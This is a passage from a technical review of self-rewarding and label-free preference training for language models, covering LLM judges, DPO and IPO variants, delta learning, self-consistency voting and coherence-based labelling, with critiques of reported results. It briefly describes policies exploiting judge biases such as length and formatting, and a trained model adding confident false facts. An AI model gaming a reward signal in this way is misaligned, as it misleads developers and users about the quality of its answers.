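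*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the scoring prompt, which uses a five-point scale. A response earns one point for relevant information, a second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. Better answers can earn up to two more points.

After three rounds, a model based on Llama 2 70B outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. This result predates the benchmark's correction for long answers. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model became better at judging.

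The model learned to score responses from existing preferences before it began labelling its own. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 on human-written answers and on examples of scoring based on human rankings. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models* took scoring examples from Llama 3 70B Instruct and kept only those that gave the preferred response in a labelled pair the higher score.

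Garg and colleagues object that self-rewarding training improves how a model answers but not how it judges. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, judging did improve, even though the later rounds trained the model on responses, so the objection is too strong as stated. However, nothing in those rounds directly rewarded better judgements.

Meta-Rewarding, another 2024 method, trains the model to judge as well as to answer. The model judges a response several times, then acts as a "meta-judge" and compares the judgements. The better and worse judgements form a preference pair for training. However, the standard still comes from the same model. If it wrongly favours confident answers, it may also favour judgements that reward confidence, and repeated rounds could strengthen the error.

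*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics. Its method has the model judge individual reasoning steps, which the model first learns to do from annotated examples.

### Implicit Preference Optimization

Garg and colleagues replaced the five-point scale with one yes-or-no question. The model reads a prompt and a response, and the judging instructions ask whether the response is suitable. Its score is the probability of "Yes" as the next word, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No":

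score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

In one example, a model scored two programs for calculating Fibonacci numbers, giving the correct one 0.67 and the incorrect one 0.35. The model could have answered "No" to both and still ranked them correctly, because only the order of the scores matters.

To create training data, the model writes four responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs uses the DPO loss, not the IPO loss.

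Garg and colleagues tested it on Mistral 7B Instruct and on a version of Llama 3.2 1B that they had fine-tuned on about 15,000 demonstrations. They used 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts and compared three sources of labels. The table gives average scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following:

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50.81 | 7.83 |
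| Labels from the five-point scale | 48.02 | 5.92 |
| Labels from a separate reward model | 53.10 | 14.93 |
| Labels from the probability of "Yes" | 54.35 | 13.17 |

The paper gives Mistral's starting average as 53.50, but unlike all the other averages, this figure leaves out IFEval, the instruction-following test on which Mistral scored 40.05. With IFEval included, self-labelling raised Mistral's average by about 3.5 points, not 0.85. The reward model's labels also raised it, although the printed averages show a slight drop.

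More than half of Mistral's gain came from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o mini compared its responses with those of an older model. Mistral's AlpacaEval score rose from 68.0 to 78.2, while its IFEval score fell by almost a point. Llama's gain was even more concentrated in one test, ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where its score rose from 22.4 to 46.4. Its scores on the three tests other than ARC-Easy and IFEval stayed below 4.

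Self-labelling's lead of 1.25 points over the reward model on Mistral is too small to establish that self-labelling is better. Each test used 500 questions, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points if the models' errors are independent. The experiment also used only one random seed, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model's own labels can be about as useful as a reward model's in a small experiment.

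### A rival that often gives no preference

Garg and colleagues also tested the two scoring methods on RewardBench, a set of labelled preference pairs. With Mistral 7B Instruct as the judge, the yes-or-no method reached 78.05% accuracy and the five-point scale 17.43%. Picking at random would give about 50%.

Ties probably explain the low figure. Garg and colleagues report that the five-point judge often gave both responses the same score, and they count a pair as correct only if the preferred response scores higher. Suppose a judge ties 70 pairs out of 100 and ranks 20 of the other 30 correctly. Its accuracy is then 20%, although it ranks two-thirds of the untied pairs correctly. Counting each tie as half correct would raise the figure to 55%.

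Ties are a weakness when the scores are used to build training pairs, because they can make the choice of best and worst response arbitrary. But a tie doesn't mean that the judge ranks the wrong response higher. A more capable judge also does well by comparing responses directly. With GPT-4o mini, the yes-or-no method scored 82.6%, direct comparison 80.9% and the five-point scale 54.4%.

The training experiment was also a limited test of self-rewarding models, because Garg and colleagues ran only one round of DPO due to limited computing power, whereas Yuan and colleagues repeated the process. The comparison shows that a coarse scale is a poor way to extract preferences from small models, but it is weaker evidence about the full self-rewarding method.

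### Where the judge learned its standards

Implicit Preference Optimization needs no new preference labels for its training pairs, but Garg and colleagues used some to choose the judge's prompts. They generated a pool of prompts with GPT and tested them on 50 labelled RewardBench examples from each category. For each category, they kept the prompt that gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct the highest accuracy. Across the four categories, they used 200 labels from the same benchmark on which they then evaluated the method. They later used the code and mathematics prompts to produce the DPO training pairs.

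The preference labels used to train the judge may matter more. Meta trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on preference pairs as well as demonstrations. On RewardBench questions where the model should refuse a dangerous request, the base version chose the refusal 25% of the time and the Instruct version 91%. Mistral's score on the same questions rose from 45% before instruction tuning to 86% after it. These judges seem to have learned much of their standard for refusals after pretraining.

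Garg and colleagues write that instruction-tuned judges consistently outperformed base models, but their detailed results include exceptions. On one set of easy chat comparisons, Llama 3 8B scored 56% before instruction tuning and 24% after. Post-training changes which responses a judge prefers, and the new preferences don't always match a benchmark's labels.

Llama 3.2 1B is the cleaner test of self-labelling, because Garg and colleagues fine-tuned the base model only on demonstrations beforehand. It improved with self-labelling, so a model may not need preference training before it can produce useful labels. However, its scores were low, so this is weak evidence about larger assistants.

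A model may also struggle to notice differences in content when responses differ in style, which RM-Bench tests. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 96% on RewardBench's mathematics questions but only 52% on RM-Bench's. On code, it scored 71% on RewardBench and 52% on RM-Bench. The separate reward model also scored only 52% on RM-Bench's code questions, so human or AI labels from elsewhere don't guarantee a better judge.

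Showing a weak judge a good answer can help it score responses. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model answers each prompt once. The small model then writes several responses and scores them with the stronger model's answer as a reference. With four responses per prompt, this takes one call to the stronger model instead of the four needed to have it score each response.

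With this method, the small model can rank one of its own responses above another and learn from the comparison, whereas SPIN automatically rejects every response that differs from the stronger model's answer. Kou and colleagues describe the method as free of human preference labels and reward models, but it still needs a demonstration for every prompt. They also fine-tune the small model on such demonstrations before it starts scoring.

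### Reading labels from a trained policy

After DPO, a policy can score responses without being prompted to judge them. The log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ranks responses by their implicit reward, so a developer can calculate it for two new responses and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred. DICE, a 2024 method, uses these labels for further DPO training.

In the example of the email to a professor, the polite reply has the higher log-ratio, so it is labelled as preferred even though the trained policy still gives the curt one more often. Comparing the probabilities directly would produce the opposite label.

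An IPO-trained policy could supply labels in the same way. At IPO's optimum, τh is the difference between two responses' average win rates, so its sign shows which response has the higher rate. The policy could also estimate the size of the difference, but only if what it learned from the original pairs carries over to the new responses.

All the preference information in these labels comes from the first round of training. The policy may apply this information usefully to new prompts, but it can also extend its own mistakes to them. DICE therefore reduces the number of new labels a developer has to collect, but it still relies on the earlier ones.

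In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) offer some evidence on how accurate such labels are. They trained models of 125 million and 0.5 billion parameters on human preferences and tested them on other pairs. Labels inferred from DPO-trained models agreed with people 51% to 57% of the time. Models with an added scoring layer, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, agreed 63% to 69% of the time.

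This result suggests that a developer who already has human labels may do better by training a separate judge than by inferring preferences from a small policy. It doesn't settle how well DICE works, because the models were very small and the rule that Afzali and colleagues give for the DPO-trained models compares response probabilities without dividing by the reference probabilities.

### Extending a small set of human labels

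SPA, another 2024 method, starts with a small human-labelled dataset and uses the policy's log-ratios to label more pairs. Afzali and colleagues also start with human labels, but use a separate small model to label more pairs. They train it on 30% of the human labels, use it to label the remaining 70% of the pairs, and then train a larger model on those pairs.

Their method gives more weight to labels about which the judge is confident. If the judge's scores imply that the preferred response wins with probability p, the pair has weight

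C = 2p − 1.

A score difference of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.05, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.91. With this weight C, the IPO loss becomes C · (h − 1/(2τ))².

Online IPO instead uses the judge's probability to shrink the target margin to C/(2τ). Confidence weighting keeps the target at 1/(2τ) but weakens the pair's pull towards it. Both methods give the same gradient at the start, when h is 0, but if nothing else affects the pair, the weighted loss eventually pushes a weak preference to the same margin as a strong one.

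Afzali and colleagues trained the larger models for five passes through the data. They then used a reward model to measure how often each model's responses scored higher than those from before preference training. These are averages over three datasets, with the same 70% of pairs in both columns:

| Model and loss | Human labels | Small judge's labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B, DPO | 58.4% | 60.3% |
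| OPT 13B, IPO | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DPO | 73.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, IPO | 74.6% | 77.2% |

They also compared their method, using 30% of the human labels, with DPO training on all of them. Their method raised the average from 66.4% to 68.8% on OPT 1.3B and from 65.1% to 70.6% on Qwen2.5 7B. But on the full HH dataset of dialogues, OPT 1.3B did better with all the human labels, at 71.9% against 69.9%.

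A judge that disagrees with about a third of human labels can still provide better training data. Human annotators often disagree with each other too, and Banerjee and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 63% in earlier work on the HH data. A judge trained on tens of thousands of labels may average out some individual errors, and the weights reduce the influence of pairs it can't clearly separate.

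The evaluation may also favour the new method, because a reward model measured success and may give higher scores to the kind of consistency that another trained scorer produces. Before preference training, each larger model was fine-tuned on the responses its labels marked as preferred, so models with different labels had different starting points and were compared against different opponents. Each configuration ran only once.

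Having a model label its own responses substantially reduces the number of human labels needed, but doesn't eliminate them. In the HH data, 20% of the dataset is about 34,000 human labels, and 30% is about 51,000.

### Training a judge on its own consistency

In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to improve the judge itself without using human verdicts as training targets. Their judge compares each pair of responses eight times, each time writing a critique and naming the better response. The training label combines the average of these verdicts with the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds.

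Suppose five of the current verdicts favour A and three favour B. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the average is 0.25. If three of the four earlier labels favoured B, their average is −0.5. The two averages add up to −0.25, so the new label is B despite the current majority for A. Including the earlier labels makes the new label less sensitive to a temporary change in the judge. Reinforcement learning rewards verdicts that match the label, with a small bonus when the critique is also similar to the other critiques.

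The table gives the average accuracy of two judges on five preference benchmarks:

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| Majority vote as the label | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM | 71.0% | 73.5% |

Without the history of earlier labels, the 8B judge scored 70.4%, slightly below its starting level. Agreement between the model's labels and human labels rose from about 80% to 91.5% over 320 training steps with the full method.

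Consistency can't generally replace accuracy. A judge that always chooses the longer response is perfectly consistent, and this method would reward it for doing so. ConsistRM starts with judges that already choose correctly most of the time, so agreement among their verdicts is better evidence that the verdicts are correct.

Liang and colleagues used human labels to select the training data, although they describe the training as free of human annotations. They ran the starting judge eight times on pairs from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, and removed those on which all eight verdicts matched the human label. This left 12,098 pairs for the 8B judge. The rewards did not use the human labels, but the selection had limited training to pairs that the judge got wrong at least once.

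A developer without labels could remove every pair with a unanimous verdict, including those the judge got wrong, which Liang and colleagues' filter kept. Their results therefore show that a judge can learn from its own verdicts on pairs selected with human help, but not how well it would do if it had to select the pairs itself.

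## Can preference pairs be made without judging them?

A developer can make preference pairs without asking anyone which response is better. Sometimes the label depends on how the responses were produced. In SPIN, for example, the preferred response is always a demonstration and the rejected one is the model's own answer. The label can also come from agreement among samples, or from the probability that a second model assigns to each response. All these methods rely on an assumption about what makes a response better instead of a judgment of each pair, and the labels are wrong wherever the assumption is false.

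### Opposite prompts

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), an early method, gets both responses from one model by giving it opposite prompts. The positive prompt encourages the model to follow a principle, such as being harmless, and the negative prompt encourages it to break that principle. The response to the positive prompt is always labelled as preferred. The pairs are then used to train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

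Responses to opposite prompts differ more on average than two responses to the same prompt, so the labels should be more accurate. RLCD outperformed RLAIF on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, both when a 7-billion-parameter model generated the pairs and when a 30-billion-parameter model did.

The method assumes that the model does what the prompt encourages. A small model prompted to give harmful advice may give sensible advice anyway, and the label then depends on chance. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection and also has the model score both responses, which reintroduces judging.

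### A larger model over a smaller one

Two models of different sizes can also supply the pair. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, labelled the larger model's response as preferred. They proposed that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, the delta, even if neither is better than what it already writes and fine-tuning on the preferred response would make it worse.

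They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But when they used DPO to train it to prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word made into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, while pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The model had learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond the number of headings in either example.

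They then tried the idea on Tülu 3, an open recipe for training assistants. Its preference data contains responses from strong models to about 271,000 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but generated new pairs with small models. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks after DPO:

| Preference data | Source of labels | Average |
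|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | Model size | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | Model size | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Model size | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses | GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | GPT-4o | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored 57.5, so the trained model scored well above both models that generated its training data. GPT-4o's choice matched the size-based label on 80.5% of the pairs, and replacing the remaining labels with GPT-4o's choices made little difference to the average. When a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained on data from the same two Qwen models, it again did about as well as with the original judged pairs, scoring 55.0 against 54.8.

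### How weaker models can improve a stronger one

SPIN's loss rewards whatever demonstrators write more often than the model does. The same derivation applies here, with the larger model in place of the demonstrators and the smaller one in place of the model. With unlimited data, the best policy under the DPO loss is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (π_large(y) / π_small(y))^(1/τ).

The reward depends on the two generators and not on how good the policy is. Suppose the larger model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the smaller one 60% and the policy 80%, and that their answers differ in no other way. At τ = 1, the formula multiplies the policy's odds of a correct answer by about 1.56, which raises its accuracy from 80% to 86%.

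Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose parameters form a single vector. Training moves the student's vector in the direction found by subtracting the weaker teacher's vector from the stronger teacher's. This direction points partly towards the correct vector, since the stronger teacher is closer to it. The rest is noise, which does harm if it reinforces the student's errors. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen errors rarely point in similar directions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student with 80% accuracy.

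Language models learn from overlapping data, so their errors aren't random in this way. The formula for the best policy also rewards every difference between the generators, whether or not it affects quality. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a policy that starts out using them in 50% of its answers ends up using them in 90% at τ = 1. Adding bullet points is also easier than becoming more accurate, since the policy may not know which of its answers are correct.

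### When size is a poor guide

The size rule assumes the larger model writes the better response. This is often false for models from different families. Gemma 2 2B, for example, outperforms Qwen 1.5 4B despite having about half as many parameters. Within a family, the rule can still fail on individual prompts. GPT-4o disagreed with it on about a fifth of the Qwen pairs, which suggests such failures are common.

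A correct label may not be enough either. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired models grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model left it worse than before. The probabilities of both responses fell. Because all three generators were much stronger than the student, this may have taught it to avoid good answers.

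Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a fixed pair of generators has a more basic problem. Each model has habits, so the policy can learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of what makes it better. Suppose one guesses the label from a single feature, choosing at random when both responses have it or neither does. If the larger model shows the feature with probability p_large and the smaller one with probability p_small, the guess is right with probability

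½ + ½ · |p_large − p_small|.

With the bullet-point rates above, style predicts 75% of the labels. If the two models answer correctly 70% and 60% of the time, correctness predicts only 55%. More pairs from the same two models wouldn't change either figure. When a judge labels pairs drawn from many models, a given stylistic feature appears sometimes in the preferred response and sometimes in the rejected one, so it predicts the label less well.

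Curci and colleagues found such shortcuts in their data. They trained a classifier to tell preferred from rejected responses to school mathematics questions using only formatting, such as bold text and heading marks. It scored a random preferred response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators, and close to 100% of the time for another. Length was another clue, as Gemma 2 27B wrote a longer response than Gemma 2 9B on 87% of prompts. In the original judged pairs, the preferred response was longer only 55% of the time.

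Training on pairs labelled by size also gave poor results. The original judged data raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Pairs labelled by size lowered it by 0.14 points on average across several choices of generators, even though the policies ranked more of these training pairs correctly than they did with judged data.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier success on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, because Curci and colleagues used different generators and never tried preferring responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Their comparison also changes both the responses and the source of the labels, so it can't isolate the effect of removing the judge. To test the effect of variety, they used nine generators and assigned labels by the generators' benchmark results. The average gain rose from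 0.82 to 2.00 points on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 on Qwen 2 1.5B, but Mistral 7B did not benefit. These gains were all well below those from judged data.

They didn't remove the style differences and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect. One way to reduce such differences is to have an AI model revise a response, then treat the revision as preferred. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used this method. The two versions can share most of their wording, but the method assumes that the revision is an improvement.

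Switching to IPO would cap the target margin on each pair, but it wouldn't stop the policy from learning the wrong feature.

### Size-labelled pairs in open models

Developers of two open model families have labelled preference pairs by model size, mainly to train models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pairs for 200,000 prompts, with Qwen3 32B's response preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's. The developers had too few open reasoning models to generate responses from a varied pool. Further fine-tuning on the 32B model's reasoning made their model worse, but DPO on the pairs helped.

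For the 7-billion-parameter version, scores rose on 11 of 17 benchmarks after DPO. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 57.6 to 62.7, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 67.8 to 75.1. IFEval fell from 77.9 to 75.9. These figures show the effect of adding the DPO stage but don't compare it with training on judged pairs.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) used pairs from the same two Qwen models to train the reasoning mode of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, and Tülu 3's judged pairs to train its ordinary mode. The developers trained on both kinds with Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, so their results don't show how much the size-based labels contributed.

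The version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long reasoning trace was also trained on both kinds of data. According to *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), the developers added weak models to the judged pool, took the worst response as the rejected one, and included pairs labelled by model size. *Olmo 3* reports that the two sources gave complementary gains. Geng and Lambert also mention problems that benchmark averages can hide, including length bias and models that gave their name as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. For the reasoning model, the developers filtered such claims out of the preferred responses.

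### The most common answer

When a question has a short final answer, the label can come from a vote among a model's own responses. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) marks a response that gives the most common answer as preferred and one that gives the least common answer as rejected. The loss weights each pair by the difference in votes divided by the number of samples.

Suppose we ask a model eight times how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. Five responses give 3 hours 25 minutes, two give 4 hours 25 minutes and one gives 3 hours 45 minutes. One of the five matching responses becomes the preferred response, and the 3 hours 45 minutes response becomes the rejected one. The pair's weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A 4 to 4 tie would have zero weight, so the model would learn nothing from the pair. Ties are therefore harmless, although self-consistency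 produces more of them than a trained reward model does.

The method relies on the majority answer being right. This is reasonable when correct reasoning leads to one answer and mistakes lead to many different ones. It fails when most responses contain the same mistake. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5p, but 10p is a tempting answer. If six of eight responses give 10p and two give 5p, the method labels a wrong response as preferred and a correct one as rejected. The weight is again 0.5, so weighting by the vote doesn't protect against this error.

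Agreement among the model's answers increased with every round of training. The paper suggests three causes: the model became more accurate, preference training reduced the variety of its responses, and the model learned to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. Only the first necessarily means better answers, so rising agreement doesn't prove that the model is improving. Agreement-based training can also collapse if it continues for too long.

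Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. A program can compare two journey times, but eight emails to a professor will probably all be different.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), looks for agreement across a whole dataset instead of among answers to one question. It starts with unlabelled examples, such as pairs of responses, and searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. The score of a labelled dataset is

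α · Σ log P(label i | example i, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

The pretrained language model supplies the probabilities, and α sets the weight of the first term. Labelling A better than B and also B better than A, for example, would be a contradiction.

Suppose there are six pairs, and the labels favour the more helpful response in each. If the model gives each label a 90% probability when shown the other five, the first term is 6 · log 0.9, or −0.63, before it is multiplied by α. If the labels are random and the model gives each one a 50% probability, the term is −4.16. The search therefore favours the helpful labelling, although no one has defined helpfulness.

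For large datasets, ICM first labels everything with the pretrained model and removes contradictions. It then divides the data into parts. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on the other parts and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. Once every part has new labels, the process repeats. No copy relabels an example it has just trained on, so a label is kept only if it fits a pattern in the rest of the data.

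Training on ICM's labels matched training on correct labels in tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness. On a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, training on ICM's labels beat training on crowdworkers' labels. The paper also reports that a reward model trained without human labels, and an assistant trained with that reward model, outperformed their human-supervised counterparts.

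One explanation, from *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), is that many sets of labels could fit the same examples, and coherence favours those that are simplest to describe using the pretrained model. The pretrained model is a good guide because it has learned from so much text. The paper calls the whole process semi-supervised because of this pretraining, even though the search for labels uses no supervision. Human judgements in the pretraining text still influence the result.

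ICM assumes that the most coherent labelling is the one the developer wants. In the six-pair example, labels that always favour the longer response might each be predictable with 95% probability. Their score would be −0.31, so ICM would select them over labels based on helpfulness. The method also can't discover a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. When the intended rule was to prefer poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. A developer with an unusual standard therefore still has to state it or provide examples. Long inputs are also a problem, because the original search needs to fit many examples into the model's context at once.

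### Another model's probabilities

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward responses that a second model, the verifier, finds likely. The verifier reads the response and gives a probability to each token in turn. Its surprise at a token is

−log P_verifier(token | prompt and earlier tokens),

and the reward is this quantity with its sign reversed. In one of their examples, a thoughtful answer has an average surprise of 0.6 and an empty one 3.4, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 55% and 3%. The verifier doesn't receive a judging prompt or write a verdict.

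Training uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, in this case eight. It favours tokens whose rewards are above the average for their position. GRPO doesn't need explicit pairs, although a developer could make them by preferring the response with the lowest average surprise.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters using prompts from UltraFeedback without its labels. Two language models then judged the trained models against their original versions on 805 prompts. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of these comparisons. A win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

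The paper also reports that the method matches DPO on OLMo 2 1B. This overstates the result, since the model trained without labels won only 44.0% of direct comparisons with the DPO version. The two were closer against a common opponent, where the model trained without labels won 36.2% of comparisons and the DPO version won 37.6%. Their shared starting model won 31.0%.

A separate verifier contributes preferences that the policy didn't learn from its own training. It also stops the policy from earning a higher reward just by becoming more confident in its own answers. To measure this contribution, Gorbett and Shirazi trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B with several verifiers and compared each result with the starting model:

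| Verifier | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B itself | 63.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 70.0% |

The model improved even when the verifier provided no useful information, so part of the gain must have another source. Using a copy of the model as the verifier worked better, and using the larger model from another family added a further 7 points. The Gemma verifier had already been trained to follow instructions, so its probabilities reflect whatever demonstrations and preferences its developers used in that training.

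This method assumes that a good response is one another model would be likely to write. If optimised fully, it also favours repeating the same answer. If the verifier gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a policy earns the highest average reward by always giving the first. A KL penalty would limit this, but its strength is zero in the reported settings. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse, though they trained for only one pass through 5,000 prompts.

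Likely text can also be false. When asked for the capital of Australia, Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct originally answered only "Canberra". After training, it added that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has over 3 million people. All three claims are wrong, but they are written in the familiar style of an encyclopedia, which a verifier may predict easily.

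## How can a model learn from its own labels, and where does that stop?

A model that labels its own responses receives no new information about the world or about what people prefer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, therefore ask why its scores should rise at all. They answer that a model can hold knowledge it seldom uses when it writes, and that training can make this knowledge easier to reach. This could happen because the model judges responses better than it writes them, or because training concentrates probability on responses the model already rates highly.

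### When judging is easier than writing

Suppose a model is right half the time on every question. It writes two responses to each question and picks one. Both are right in a quarter of the pairs and both are wrong in another quarter, so the choice matters only in the remaining half. If the model picks the right response in 70% of those, the chosen responses are right 25% + 0.7 × 50% = 60% of the time. Training on them could raise accuracy from 50% to about 60% without outside labels.

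Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap:

gap = average quality of the responses after selection by the judge − average quality of all responses.

In the example, the gap is 10 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the distance to a perfect score. In the example, this is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Either gap can be positive only if the model's responses to the same prompt vary in quality. If the model always answered the same half of the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly, no pair would contain one right and one wrong response, so the judge could not improve the score.

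The results of later rounds depend on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. If its errors are random, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, 70% and 78%, and approaches 100% over further rounds. If the judge instead always picks correctly on 70% of the questions and always picks wrongly on the rest, the first round again gives 60%, but the second gives 67.5% and accuracy never passes 70%. The first-round result is therefore a poor guide to how far the process can go.

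To measure the gap, Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per prompt from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, none of which had been through instruction tuning. Each model then scored its own responses. On school mathematics, the smallest models mostly gained nothing, while the relative gap grew with the computing power used in pretraining, at least for judges that explained their scores. The results on trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles were very different:

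| Qwen-2 model | Trivia: accuracy, gap | Sudoku: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9%, 0.0 | 0.6%, 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1%, 0.8 | 2.1%, −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5%, 0.3 | 8.8%, 17.0 |

Checking a trivia answer requires the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that doesn't know the answer can't recognise it either. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but only the largest model could check one reliably enough to benefit from its own labels.

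When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. Some of the rise in accuracy came from the 7B and 14B models learning the required answer format in the first round, rather than from better reasoning. Responses also became less varied. Given many attempts at a question, models from later rounds were less likely to produce at least one correct answer, perhaps because the judge had rejected rare correct answers.

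A judge may also score its own responses too highly. When Song and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 more often than any other score, which they describe as self-bias. A judge that scores all responses too highly would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't establish that the models favour their own responses over equally good ones from other sources. Such a bias matters most when the candidates come from different models, which is why Tsai and colleagues allowed for GPT-4o's. When both responses come from the judge, raising both scores equally can't change their order, though it does produce ties.

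### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues use the word sharpening for any training that moves a model towards the responses it scores highest itself. The score can come from a prompted judge, but their theory uses the simplest option, the log-probability that the original model gives to a response. Let y\*(x) be the most likely response to prompt x. A policy π is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P[π(y\*(x)|x) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ 1 − ε,

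where the outer probability is over prompts. On all but a fraction ε of prompts, the policy must give the original model's favourite response a probability of at least 1 − δ.

A model can need training to give its own most likely response because it writes one token at a time, and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely response. Suppose a response starts with "A" 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two endings, while "B" has only one ending. The response starting with "B" is the most likely, at 40% against 30% for each of the others, but a model that always picks the most likely next token will start with "A". This can't happen if one response has a probability above one half.

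With log-probability as the reward, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + 1/τ).

If the model prefers one answer to another 60% to 40%, training at τ = 1 squares these probabilities and rescales them to 69% and 31%. At τ = 0.1 the first answer reaches 99%. One version of the training minimises

[τh − (log π_ref(y) − log π_ref(y′))]²,

where h is the log-ratio margin of y over y′. This is close to IPO's loss before labels replace the average win rates, with the model's own log-probabilities supplying the target.

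Sampling limits what sharpening can achieve. If the favourite response has a probability of one in a thousand, the model must sample about a thousand responses to find it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that samples and scores responses needs a number of samples proportional to the average of 1/π_ref(y\*(x)|x), the inverse of the favourite response's probability.

For sharpening to improve answers, the likelier ones must also tend to be better. Huang and colleagues tested this on seven models and six tasks by drawing 50 responses and keeping the likeliest. This often gave better answers than choosing the likeliest token at each step. On mathematics problems, correct responses from Phi-3.5 Mini, a small Microsoft model, tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

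### Guarantees for repeated self-rewarding

Huang and colleagues analysed a single round. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to many rounds, with the latest model supplying both the reward and the reference policy each time. They measure how diffuse the starting model is by

κ₀ = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's most likely response).

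This number can be very large for long texts. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

For one round with n pairs of responses, Fu and colleagues prove that hard cases exist in which every method fails on at least a share of prompts of order

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n),

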